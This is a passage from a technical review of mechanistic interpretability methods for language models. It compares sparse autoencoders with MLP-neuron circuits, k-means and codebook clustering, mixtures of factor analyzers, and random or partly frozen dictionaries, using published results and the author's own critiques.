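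### Circuits made of MLP activations

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the subject–verb test on Llama-3.1-8B and added MLP activations as a candidate basis. For each task, they used 300 sentence pairs to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. For comparison, they used public SAEs with an expansion factor of 8, trained on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. Error terms could again be included in the circuit as single nodes.

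Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates. But they were somewhat larger than SAE circuits when Arora and colleagues ranked units with integrated gradients, as Marks and colleagues had. This method moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one sentence of the pair to its value on the other, averages the gradient over those steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in activation. The result is approximate, and using ten steps requires ten backward passes.

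Switching to another ranking method, relevance patching (RelP), closed the remaining gap. RelP replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output on the current input. For instance, Llama uses the function SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. RelP holds σ(x) at its current value, so the function becomes multiplication by a constant. It also holds the attention weights and normalization factors fixed. A single backward pass then gives every unit's score.

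Llama's MLPs are gated, so each entry of h is a product of two terms that both depend on the layer's input. Multiplying the input by the gradient would count this product twice, so RelP halves the gradient there. RelP's changes affect only the ranking, since Arora and colleagues tested the finished circuits on the unmodified model.

With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP only slightly improved the SAE circuits for MLP outputs and did not improve those for the residual stream. It also seems to work well for units other than neurons. On the circuit tests in *MIB*, where the units are whole attention heads and MLPs, its average error on Llama was 0.08, level with the best existing method.

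The result also held when the circuit search used only the original sentences, without counterparts of the opposite grammatical number. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B showed a similar pattern, although Arora and colleagues describe the neurons in these models only as close to and competitive with the SAEs, rather than tied with them.

The circuits are sparse in the sense that only a few neurons matter for a given task. Most of Llama's neurons are still nonzero on a given token, whereas most SAE latents are exactly zero. The circuits also include only MLP neurons and leave attention running in full, so 200 neurons do not fully explain how the model chooses the correct verb.

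### How the earlier baseline helped SAEs

The formula m = W_down h has the same form as the equation x ≈ b + Dz from the first section, with b = 0. The columns of W_down are the atoms, and the MLP activations are the coefficients. Llama's MLP outputs therefore already have a dictionary of 14,336 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, an expansion factor of 3.5. An SAE trained on these outputs learns a second dictionary for them.

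Suppose a single neuron controls some behavior. Its column of W_down will usually have thousands of non-zero entries, so a researcher working with the coordinates of m needs many of them to reproduce the neuron's effect. An SAE that has learned the column as an atom can do it with one latent. The SAE then looks thousands of times more concise than "neurons", but it has only undone the mixing by W_down, which the researcher could have avoided by reading h.

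Using MLP outputs instead of MLP activations could account for much of the advantage that Marks and colleagues reported for SAEs. They needed at least 15 times as many neurons as SAE nodes, and switching to MLP activations makes circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama. However, the two figures come from different models, and the earlier circuits also included attention and the residual stream. Finding out exactly how much of the original gap would disappear would require retesting Pythia-70M with MLP activations.

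Newer architectures may be another reason neurons now do so well. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating lets an MLP hold more features without becoming less sparse, and that model designers may have been selecting for sparsity unintentionally. Mixture-of-experts models enforce sparsity directly by sending each token through only a few of many sub-networks. The architectural explanation is plausible but untested, because all three of their models have gated MLPs. It also cannot explain the difference between h and m, which are in the same layer of the same model.

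### Standard dimensions against SAEs in *MIB*

Mueller and colleagues tested whether a method can isolate a specific variable that the model computes. One such variable is the carried 1 in addition. While the model processes 17 + 25, which requires a carry, the experimenter replaces the values of selected units with their values from a run on 30 + 47, which does not. If those units hold the carry and nothing else, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the predicted answer.

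For each unsupervised method, a mask learned from training data selects the units to copy. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method, learns its own directions for each variable. The table gives scores averaged across layers for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first two variables come from multiple-choice science questions.

| Variable and model | DAS | Standard dimensions | PCA | SAE |
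|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, Gemma | 88 | 82 | 78 | 70 |
| Answer, Llama | 88 | 85 | 84 | 74 |
| Position of the answer, Gemma | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 |
| Position of the answer, Llama | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 |
| Carried one, Gemma | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 |
| Carried one, Llama | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 |

The SAEs never outperformed the standard dimensions, and they scored 9 to 14 points lower on the science questions. In the best single layer, the standard dimensions reached 99% and 100% for the answer, compared with 89% and 94% for the SAEs.

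Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons, but the "neurons" in these tests are coordinates of the residual stream. These axes are arbitrary, so it is surprising that they do so well. They probably do because the score doesn't penalize the mask for selecting many coordinates, and a large set of coordinates contains part of every direction. The result is good evidence that public SAEs offer no advantage for locating a known variable when labelled examples are available. It does not show that individual coordinates are meaningful, and it is separate from the finding about MLP activations.

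### Whether people can describe the neurons

Supporters of SAEs can reply that a small circuit is of little use if nobody can tell what its units do. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) write that circuits of raw components are dense and hard to read because the components are polysemantic. They also acknowledge that SAE dictionaries are so large that the usual methods of searching for circuits require an impractical amount of computation. The results on Llama are evidence against the claim that neuron circuits must be dense, but they do not show whether people can read those circuits.

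The most encouraging evidence is a case study by Arora and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The search returned 257 neurons. Each already had an automatic description, which was chosen from 20 written by a language model because it best predicted the neuron's activations. Arora and colleagues used these descriptions to pick out 23 neurons and sort them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". An earlier study that used a trained dictionary had found the same six categories in a different model.

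They then changed the activations of each of the six groups, and for five of them the model's top answer changed. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing one neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tried. The model uses these neurons roughly as their descriptions suggest. But these 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions were particularly meaningful.

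The subject–verb circuits are a harder test because nobody filtered the published list of top neurons for clarity. The strongest neuron on the sentence's subject has two descriptions, one for positive and one for negative activations. They mention the token "podem" (Portuguese for "they can") and "direct references to objects or concepts". Neither mentions English plurals. But Arora and colleagues read the examples themselves and found that the neuron activates negatively on plural subjects in English, such as "they". Another neuron, described as responding to "words indicating qualities or categories", turned out to respond to plural nouns in several languages.

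So the automatic descriptions understate how relevant these neurons are, and better descriptions would help. But the neurons themselves are also part of the difficulty. One of the most important responds to the English word "it" on its positive side and to assorted Russian nouns and pronouns on its negative side. Both have something to do with grammatical number, but a person looking at the neuron alone would struggle to guess its role. When Arora and colleagues also traced the links between neurons, they needed about 100,000 links to get above 80% faithfulness. They accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they propose clustering the neurons.

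SAE latents are therefore still easier for people to describe than raw neurons, but they lose most of their advantage in circuit size when compared with MLP activations. The evidence on descriptions is somewhat indirect. Bricken and colleagues rated MLP neurons, but in a tiny model, and the crowdworkers who rated units inside circuits saw neurons from somewhere other than the MLP activations. A blinded rating of latents and MLP activations from the same circuits in a model such as Llama would be a much better test.

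## Clustering and codebooks

Clustering sorts activations into groups and describes each activation by the average of its group, whereas PCA, ICA, semi-NMF and SAEs rebuild each activation as a sum of several directions. Few papers have compared clustering directly with SAEs on language models. In those papers, clusters often work better than SAEs for changing a model's behavior or removing a concept, but a single cluster poorly describes an activation that contains several independent features.

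### k-means as a dictionary

The standard clustering algorithm, k-means, looks for k centroids ν₁, …, νₖ that make the following error small:

error = Σᵢ Σ ‖x − νᵢ‖², where the inner sum runs over the activations x in cluster i

The researcher chooses k and a set of starting centroids, for example k activations picked at random. The algorithm then repeats two steps until the assignments stop changing:

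1. Assign every activation to its nearest centroid.
2. Move every centroid to the average of the activations assigned to it.

As with semi-NMF, neither step can increase the error, but the result may be a local minimum. The first step compares every activation with every centroid, which takes about as many multiplications as running an SAE encoder with k latents. k-means therefore takes little compute with a few hundred centroids and much more with tens of thousands.

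K-means can be seen as a dictionary whose atoms are the cluster centroids. Each activation gets a one-hot code, which records its cluster but not how strongly it belongs to that cluster or what else is present in the activation.

Three atoms exactly rebuild the six points of the hexagon from the first section, because two atoms can be active at once. k-means needs six centroids to do the same, one for each point. With only three, its best solution pairs neighboring corners and puts a centroid at the midpoint of each pair, which explains 75% of the variance. One cluster then contains f₁ and f₁ + f₂, while f₁ + f₃ belongs to another, so no cluster corresponds to the presence of f₁.

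The gap grows quickly with the number of features. If p features switch on and off independently, there are 2ᵖ combinations. K-means may need a centroid for each, or slightly fewer if some combinations give the same point, while a sparse dictionary needs only p atoms. For 20 features, that is about a million centroids against 20 atoms. Sparsity reduces the number of combinations, but 100 features with at most three active at a time still have 166,751, far more than the 100 atoms a dictionary needs.

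Clustering needs even more centroids when features vary in strength. If a single feature takes every strength between 0 and 1, the data fill a line segment, and halving the typical error takes twice as many centroids. If ten features vary independently, halving the error takes about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many. A dictionary atom doesn't need copies for different strengths, because its coefficient can take any value.

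### SAEs as maps over regions

SAEs also divide activation space into regions, one for each set of latents that can be active together, and apply a single affine map in each. k-means is the special case in which the output is constant in each region. Budd and colleagues show that replacing an SAE's encoder with a code that is constant in each region and dropping the sparsity penalty makes its loss exactly the k-means error.

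The regions themselves are also related. The nearest centroid to x is the one with the largest value of

νᵢ · x − ½‖νᵢ‖²

because ‖x‖² is the same for all of them. This is a dot product plus a constant, the same form as an SAE's pre-activation. A TopK SAE with one active latent could therefore divide the space exactly as k-means does. It would then multiply the chosen atom by the pre-activation, whereas k-means always multiplies by 1. An SAE's biases are free to take other values, which shifts the boundaries between regions. Budd and colleagues prove that the result is always a power diagram, a version of the nearest-centroid map in which each centroid has its own handicap.

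An SAE with K of its m latents active has as many possible regions as there are ways to choose K items from m. For m = 16,384 and K = 64, that is about 10¹⁸⁰ regions, although many may be empty. K-means with 16,384 centroids has only 16,384. The SAE can have so many regions because they share atoms, which also makes it less accurate than a separate PCA in every region. The 100-point experiment in the section on PCA illustrates this tradeoff, but it has only three clusters in two dimensions, so it can't show how large the difference in accuracy is in a language model.

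An SAE can also drift towards clustering during training. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) introduced the TopK rule and tested it on images of handwritten digits. When only 15 units were allowed to be active from the start, the network assigned individual units to groups of training images, much as k-means would. The units selected early kept being selected, and others never learned anything. Starting with 100 active units and gradually lowering the number to 15 solved the problem.

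### Clusters with their own subspaces

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, tested something close to clustering with local PCA on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), describes an activation in region k as

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the region's center and the columns of Wₖ span a small subspace of variation around it. The method treats each region as a Gaussian cloud, so an activation near a boundary can belong partly to several regions. The researchers ran k-means on 4 million residual-stream activations to get the starting centers, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent on 100 million activations. They used between 1,000 and 32,000 regions, each with a ten-dimensional subspace.

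Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National", and others covered a broad theme such as movies. With more regions, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad even at 32,000. Broader concepts, such as emotions, often extended over several neighboring regions, so the center of any single region would only partly describe the concept.

The researchers compared MFA with SAEs on steering and on locating variables that the model computes. MFA beat large SAEs at locating variables. It also beat a strong supervised masking method on 5 of 8 tasks and often came close to distributed alignment search, the supervised method that scored highest on most of the variables in *MIB*. In steering, region centers did better than SAE latents in most settings, typically with about twice the score for coherence and fit to the concept.

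The steering result comes closest to testing plain clustering, because it uses only the centers. But the intervention may explain part of the advantage. Shafran and colleagues move the activation partway towards the center, which also removes some of its original content and keeps it near values the model normally produces. An SAE atom is a direction, so it provides no such target. A fairer test would steer with the SAE by moving the activation towards the average of the activations on which a latent fires.

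They also report that, on average, 75% of the SAE latents active on a token were not directly interpretable from the context, whereas both the region and the variation within it were highly interpretable. The claim about variation needs some caution because, as Shafran and colleagues point out, rotating the axes within a region's subspace does not change the likelihood that MFA maximizes, so the individual axes are partly arbitrary. Yet their human and automated annotators rarely answered "no pattern" when labelling the ends of these axes. This may be because most directions in a small region are meaningful, or because it is easy to find a pattern in a dozen similar passages.

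MFA is also too large to be a lightweight substitute for an SAE. With 32,000 regions, it has 352,000 centers and axes, or about 1.4 billion parameters for Llama. Its results support using regions as the unit of analysis, but they don't show that a quick run of k-means would work as well.

### Codebook features

Adding several centroids together is another way around the limit of one per activation. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, built this into the model. They inserted a codebook, usually of 10,000 vectors called codes, at every attention head or after every MLP. Each codebook replaces the incoming activation with the unweighted sum of the k codes most similar to it by cosine similarity. Replacing a vector with entries from a fixed list is called vector quantization.

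As in k-means, every chosen code has a coefficient of 1. But 10,000 codes with k = 8 can produce about 2⁹¹ different sums, so one codebook transmits at most 91 bits per token, compared with 14 bits for a single code. Because the number of active codes is fixed, the method fits some data poorly. In the hexagon example, three codes with k = 2 can produce the three pairs of features but none of the single features.

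The model has to adapt to this bottleneck, so Tamkin and colleagues finetuned the whole network on next-token prediction, with an extra loss that keeps the codes close to the activations they replace. The choice of codes has no useful gradient, so each training step updates only the chosen codes. The table gives next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text for Pythia models, all finetuned on the same data.

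| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 410M parameters, no codebooks | 50.5% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, k = 64 | 48.4% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, k = 8 | 46.7% |
| 410M, MLP codebooks, k = 100 | 42.5% |
| 160M parameters, no codebooks | 46.8% |

With k = 8, performance drops about as much as it would from switching to a model less than half the size. Splitting each MLP output into 16 pieces, each with its own codebook, raised the MLP version's accuracy to 48.5%.

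These figures depend on finetuning the model. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the model and trained only the codebooks to reconstruct activations, as one would train an SAE, accuracy was 28.4%, compared with 46.2% for the finetuned version in the same test. They did not tune each variant thoroughly, and the codebooks replaced activations in all 24 layers at once, while tests of SAEs usually replace those in one layer. Even so, the result suggests that accuracy depends heavily on finetuning. A researcher who uses codebook features is therefore studying a new model that performs slightly worse than the original.

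To test what the codes mean, Tamkin and colleagues first trained a small transformer on sequences from an artificial system with 100 known states. Its MLP layers had 128 neurons each. Codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same recall. Replacing the codes in the MLP layers with those of another state shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to that state. The experiment's weakness is that the network they analyzed, which had one code per codebook, produced valid transitions only 64% of the time, compared with 97% for the network without codebooks.

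On ordinary text, codes detected simple patterns, such as years beginning with 2, with over 30% higher precision on average than the best neuron. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison favors the codes, because they chose codes that already looked interpretable and wrote the patterns to fit them. They partly offset this by searching every neuron in the network for the best match.

They also steered the Wikipedia model by activating codes for four topics. Without steering, 2.5% to 27.5% of the generated texts mentioned the topic. Replacing one code in each relevant codebook raised this to 32.5% to 55%, and replacing all of them raised it to 75% to 95%. The scoring only checked for keywords, so "game" alone counted as a mention of video games. It did not measure whether the text still made sense. None of these experiments included an SAE, so they show that discrete codes can be useful,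 but not that such codes are better than graded latents.

### k-means against an early SAE in vision

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared k-means directly with an SAE on a 256-neuron early layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. They gave each direction an "interpretability index", which is the average similarity between the five images with the highest activation, using a similarity measure based on another image network.

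k-means scored −0.0159, higher than neurons, PCA, ICA, NMF and the SAE, whose best setting scored −0.0188. The units are arbitrary, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Using 128, 256 or 512 centroids made no noticeable difference.

The SAE followed a 2022 design with one hidden layer and an L1 penalty. Klindt and colleagues varied its width and penalty, but the design predates the changes that later reduced shrinkage in SAEs for language models. The index probably also favors k-means. A centroid is in the middle of a group of similar activations, so the images closest to it are likely to look alike, and the index measures little besides this similarity. The index agreed moderately well with human judgments in early layers, where its area under the curve reached 0.71 (chance is 0.5).

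k-means directions also scored higher than neurons in untrained networks. Part of their advantage therefore comes from the images and the architecture, not from anything the network learned. In a related test, the lead over neurons was largest when the researchers compared images by average color and smallest when they compared them by category.

### Removing clusters from text classifiers

In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared clustering, vector quantization and SAEs on language models, using movie reviews, toxic comments and news topics. For each text, they found the token that mattered most to the prediction and looked up its centroid, code or SAE latents. They then removed the corresponding direction or directions from the representation of the whole text and measured how far a probe's accuracy fell. A larger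 drop was supposed to mean that the method had found a concept the classification depends on.

On Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, removing centroids lowered accuracy by 5% to 24% across the three datasets, while removing SAE latents never lowered it by more than 2%. The results were mixed on BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that the researchers had finetuned for each task. On news topics, removing SAE latents lowered accuracy by 55% to 82%, compared with 10.5% and 46.7% for removing centroids. On toxic comments, removing centroids lowered accuracy more. The researchers' own method, which uses codes from one layer to predict a later layer, beat clustering in most cases but not on Llama.

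A large drop in accuracy is ambiguous here. On movie reviews, which are either positive or negative, some methods reduced the probe's accuracy on RoBERTa to about 6%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the removal had reversed the probe's answers instead of erasing the information. Removing a centroid can also do more damage than removing a few narrow latents, because a centroid is an average of whole activations and contains everything its members have in common. The results on Llama and Qwen show that centroids carry a lot of task-relevant information, but they don't show that each centroid corresponds to one concept.

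In a separate test, people who saw word clouds of the concepts predicted the model's answer correctly 78% of the time with Garg and colleagues' method and 54% of the time with clustering. The test did not include SAEs.

### Data that suit clustering

Clustering suffices when each item belongs to one of a limited number of kinds and the differences within a kind don't matter. The states in the artificial sequences clearly fit this description, since exactly one holds at a time. Tasks such as sorting sentences by their function can come close to fitting it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* looks for types of reasoning step in the activations of whole sentences. Its 2025 experiments use a TopK SAE with a deliberately small dictionary and few active latents, which the paper describes as a form of subspace clustering. But a sentence may contain more than one type of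 step, which plain k-means could not represent.

The residual stream at a single token is much less suited to clustering, because it can encode the current word, the language, the topic and the grammar at once. Clusters will mostly follow whichever of these causes the largest differences, and split the others among many centroids. A researcher can check for this by increasing k. If the data fall into separate kinds, the error levels off once each kind has a centroid. If features combine freely, the error keeps falling slowly, and a dictionary that can combine atoms is the better choice. Its atoms need not come from SAE training and can even be stored activations.

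## Random and frozen dictionaries

A dictionary can use atoms that were not learned. The simplest are random directions, which require no data. In the 2023 comparison, random directions were far harder to describe than SAE latents. In 2026, however, Korznikov and colleagues reported that SAEs with a random encoder or decoder score almost as well as fully trained ones. In their detailed results, the match is weaker and less consistent than that, and their most successful baseline learns a good deal.

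### What random atoms can reconstruct

Take any activation x with d entries and a random unit vector. Their cosine similarity is roughly Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The largest of m draws from a Gaussian lies about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean, so the best of m random atoms has a cosine with x of about

√(2 ln m / d)

For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 atoms in 2,304 dimensions. At that size, the best random atom has a cosine of about 0.10 with an activation x. An atom with cosine c explains a fraction c² of the squared length of x, so the best random atom explains only about 1%.

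The formula slightly overestimates the cosine between nearest neighbors, but it is close enough for most purposes. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, uses 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, pushed slightly apart. The average cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbor was about 0.15, and the formula gives 0.16.

Many random atoms together do much better than one. Suppose an SAE picks the 160 atoms with the highest cosines and weights each by its cosine, times a common scale. The squared cosines of these atoms average about 0.0043, so they add up to S = 0.69. The atoms all lean towards x, which means that their contributions partly repeat one another, and with the best scale they explain

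S / (1 + S) = 0.41

of the squared length. An encoder can do this without any training, because its rows only need to be scaled copies of the atoms. An explained variance of about 0.4 at this size and sparsity is therefore no evidence of learning.

### Recovery of known features

Korznikov and colleagues first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations, where the true features are known. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. They then measured how close each true feature was to its nearest atom.

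In the simpler version, where every feature was active equally often, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom.

Korznikov and colleagues take this as evidence that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features, but 67% is not good reconstruction in this setting. By the estimate above, 20 atoms chosen from 3,200 random ones in 100 dimensions would explain about 61% of the variance. The three failing architectures did little better than an untrained dictionary on either measure, so comparing their reconstruction scores with this random baseline would have given a fairly accurate warning that they had not found the right features.

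In the more realistic version, some features were up to about 20,000 times as frequent as others. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. These percentages weight every feature equally, whether it occurs in 6% of samples or three in a million. If the recovered features are exactly the most frequent ones, the 7% to 9% account for roughly 50% to 60% of all the times any feature is active, and TopK's 43% account for nearly 99%. The SAEs missed most of the features, but a much smaller share of those present in a typical activation. Which measure matters depends on the use, and the share of all features recovered is more relevant to finding rare, unexpected ones.

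TopK's advantage seems specific to this kind of data, since Korznikov and colleagues found no comparable advantage on a real language model. They attribute the advantage to TopK's hard limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

*SynthSAEBench* is a more elaborate test of the same kind. Most of its 16,384 features form trees, in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is, and at most one of several siblings can be active at a time. Some features also tend to occur together, and feature frequencies follow a long-tailed distribution like those in language. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the feature directions are about as crowded as a billion features would be in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The formula gives 0.13 for a billion directions in 2,304 dimensions, which roughly agrees with their estimate. They train SAEs with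 only 4,096 latents because they expect a real model to have more features than any SAE has latents.

No architecture recovered the features perfectly here either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for its closest feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best among the SAEs, with an average F1 score of about 0.88, while logistic regression trained on labels for the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.97. Since the data are sparse sums of directions by construction, the shortfall must come from the SAEs or how they are trained, rather than from the superposition hypothesis being wrong.

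On the benchmark, an SAE that uses matching pursuit instead of an encoder also explained the most variance of any architecture but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, the other SAEs explained less variance, while this one explained more but recovered the features less well. This may be because a careful search finds more accidental overlaps to use in fewer dimensions. For 4,096 random atoms, the highest cosine expected by chance rises from about 0.10 in 1,536 dimensions to about 0.25 in 256.

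Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on *SynthSAEBench*. The average cosine between a true feature and its nearest atom was 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.50 for the rest, all well above the chance level of about 0.15. Matryoshka SAEs scored lowest, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found them best. The two groups used different training settings and metrics, so the ranking of architectures on synthetic data is not yet reliable. There is much stronger evidence that most SAEs fall well short of full recovery.

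### Three partly frozen SAEs

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three baselines that each restrict what training can change:

- A frozen decoder keeps its atoms at their random starting values. The encoder trains as usual.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each atom move, but only as long as its cosine with its starting value stays at 0.8 or more. After every training step, the researchers pull back any atom that has gone further.
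- A frozen encoder keeps its rows at random values, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.

The researchers drew the random vectors in two ways. Uniform vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. Covariance vectors come from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, which the researchers estimated from 100,000 tokens. These vectors point mostly in directions where the activations vary a lot. A covariance dictionary therefore contains some information about the model, because it uses the same matrix as PCA.

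Every SAE had an expansion factor of 32 and was trained on 500 million tokens of web text, which took about 12 hours on one GPU. The models were Gemma-2-2B, at layers 12 and 19, and Llama-3-8B, at layer 16. The tables give averages over three random seeds at an L0 of 160. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one or five latents, and the editing score is the RAVEL score.

For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each cell shows BatchTopK first and JumpReLU second.

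| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.43 / 0.46 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.59 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance | 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.55 / 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.73 / 0.74 |
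| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.48 / 0.61 | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder, covariance | 0.11 / −0.02 | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.40 / 0.42 |

The next table has the BatchTopK results for the other two layers, with Gemma-2-2B layer 19 first and Llama-3-8B layer 16 second.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
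| Fully trained | 0.89 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.51 / 0.53 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance | 0.56 / 0.43 | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.81 / 0.70 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.51 / 0.52 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.56 / 0.42 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
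| Frozen encoder, covariance | 0.52 / 0.41 | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.49 / 0.48 |

Korznikov and colleagues measured interpretability on 200 randomly chosen latents per SAE, in a single run. GPT-4o-mini described each latent and then judged which of 100 passages activated it. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

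### Do the baselines match trained SAEs?

The paper's abstract says the baselines match the trained SAE, scoring 0.87 against the SAE's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these scores don't all come from the same baseline, and no single baseline in the tables matches the trained SAE on all three. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder with covariance vectors, which scored only 0.55 for editing. The 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 for probing, below both versions of the frozen decoder.

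Fully frozen dictionaries reconstruct activations much less accurately than trained ones. At layer 12, frozen BatchTopK decoders explained 43% to 57% of the variance, compared with 85% after full training. The 43% is close to the estimated 41% that random atoms would reach with an untrained encoder. In Llama, where the dictionary has 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the same estimate gives 30%, and the measured value was 27%. So when the atoms are uniform random vectors, training the encoder seems to add almost nothing to reconstruction.

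Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the fully trained SAEs were significantly better. Five baselines, two architectures and three layers give 30 comparisons per score. The trained SAE won significantly in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for probing with one latent, and in 20 for editing. Splitting the results by baseline makes them clearer:

| Trained SAE significantly better than | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Editing |
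|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoders and decoders | 24 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Soft-frozen decoders | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

With three seeds per SAE, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, so the lack of a significant win does not prove equality. At least one of the wins is trivial, because it came against a run whose training had evidently failed. For JumpReLU on Llama, the frozen decoder with covariance vectors explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 in probing.

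That failed run also scored 0.485 on editing, the same as the working frozen decoder, so the editing scores outside layer 12 are not very informative. An edit with no effect would get 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, or 0.5 overall. In Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. At layer 12, where editing worked, the frozen decoders scored 0.55 to 0.59, which is closer to that 0.5 baseline than to the trained SAEs' 0.72. The frozen encoder with uniform vectors did better, at 0.62 to 0.64.

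The probing result is the most damaging for trained SAEs. With one latent, fully frozen decoders at layer 12 came within 0.01 to 0.05 of them, and in a single run with an L0 of 225, both scored 0.70. The gaps were larger at layer 19 and with five latents, where the best baseline was 3% to 8% behind. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that dictionary size inflates the score, because among tens of thousands of latents some will fit a concept by chance. A single-latent probing score of 0.70 is therefore very weak evidence for the quality of a new SAE of this size.

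### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder is the only baseline that performs about as well as trained SAEs in editing and interpretability, and it also comes closest to them in reconstruction. This is less surprising if a limit of 0.8 constrains an atom only loosely.

An atom at the limit can be written as

0.8 w + 0.6 u

where w is its random starting direction and u is any unit vector at right angles to w. Training can choose u freely. In 2,304 dimensions, a feature direction f is nearly at right angles to almost every w, so training can simply point u at f. The atom then has a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature, whatever the feature is. If training uses the best-placed of the 73,728 atoms, which starts at a cosine of 0.10, it can reach 0.68. The best random atom explains 1% of such a direction, while a soft-frozen atom can explain 36% to 46%.

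Several atoms together can represent a feature even better than one, because their components along the feature add up while their random parts mostly do not. For example, if four atoms each have a cosine of 0.6 with f, their sum has a cosine of 0.83 with it. A dictionary this large has room for such groups, but nobody has checked whether soft-frozen SAEs form them.

Korznikov and colleagues use the same geometry to reach a very different conclusion, that the baseline cannot learn meaningful directions. They calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any soft-frozen atom is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is right, but it applies only to exact alignment, which requires a starting cosine of at least 0.8. Every atom can still partly match the feature. A partial match would fail their synthetic test, which requires a cosine above 0.8, but many trained SAEs fail it too.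 In Chanin's audit, trained SAEs had average matches of 0.56 to 0.79 on the features of *SynthSAEBench*, a range that includes a soft-frozen atom's 0.6 to 0.68.

The choice of 0.8 came from an observation about ordinary training. In a JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, against a final 0.86, while most atoms were still close to their starting directions. After 10% of the steps it was 0.82, and the atoms' cosines with their starting directions clustered near 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues compare this to lazy training, a regime in neural network theory in which the loss falls a long way although the weights barely change. On this hypothesis, an SAE's encoder learns to select useful combinations from a large random dictionary, with small adjustments, rather than the SAE discovering new directions. They stress that they have not confirmed this mechanism.

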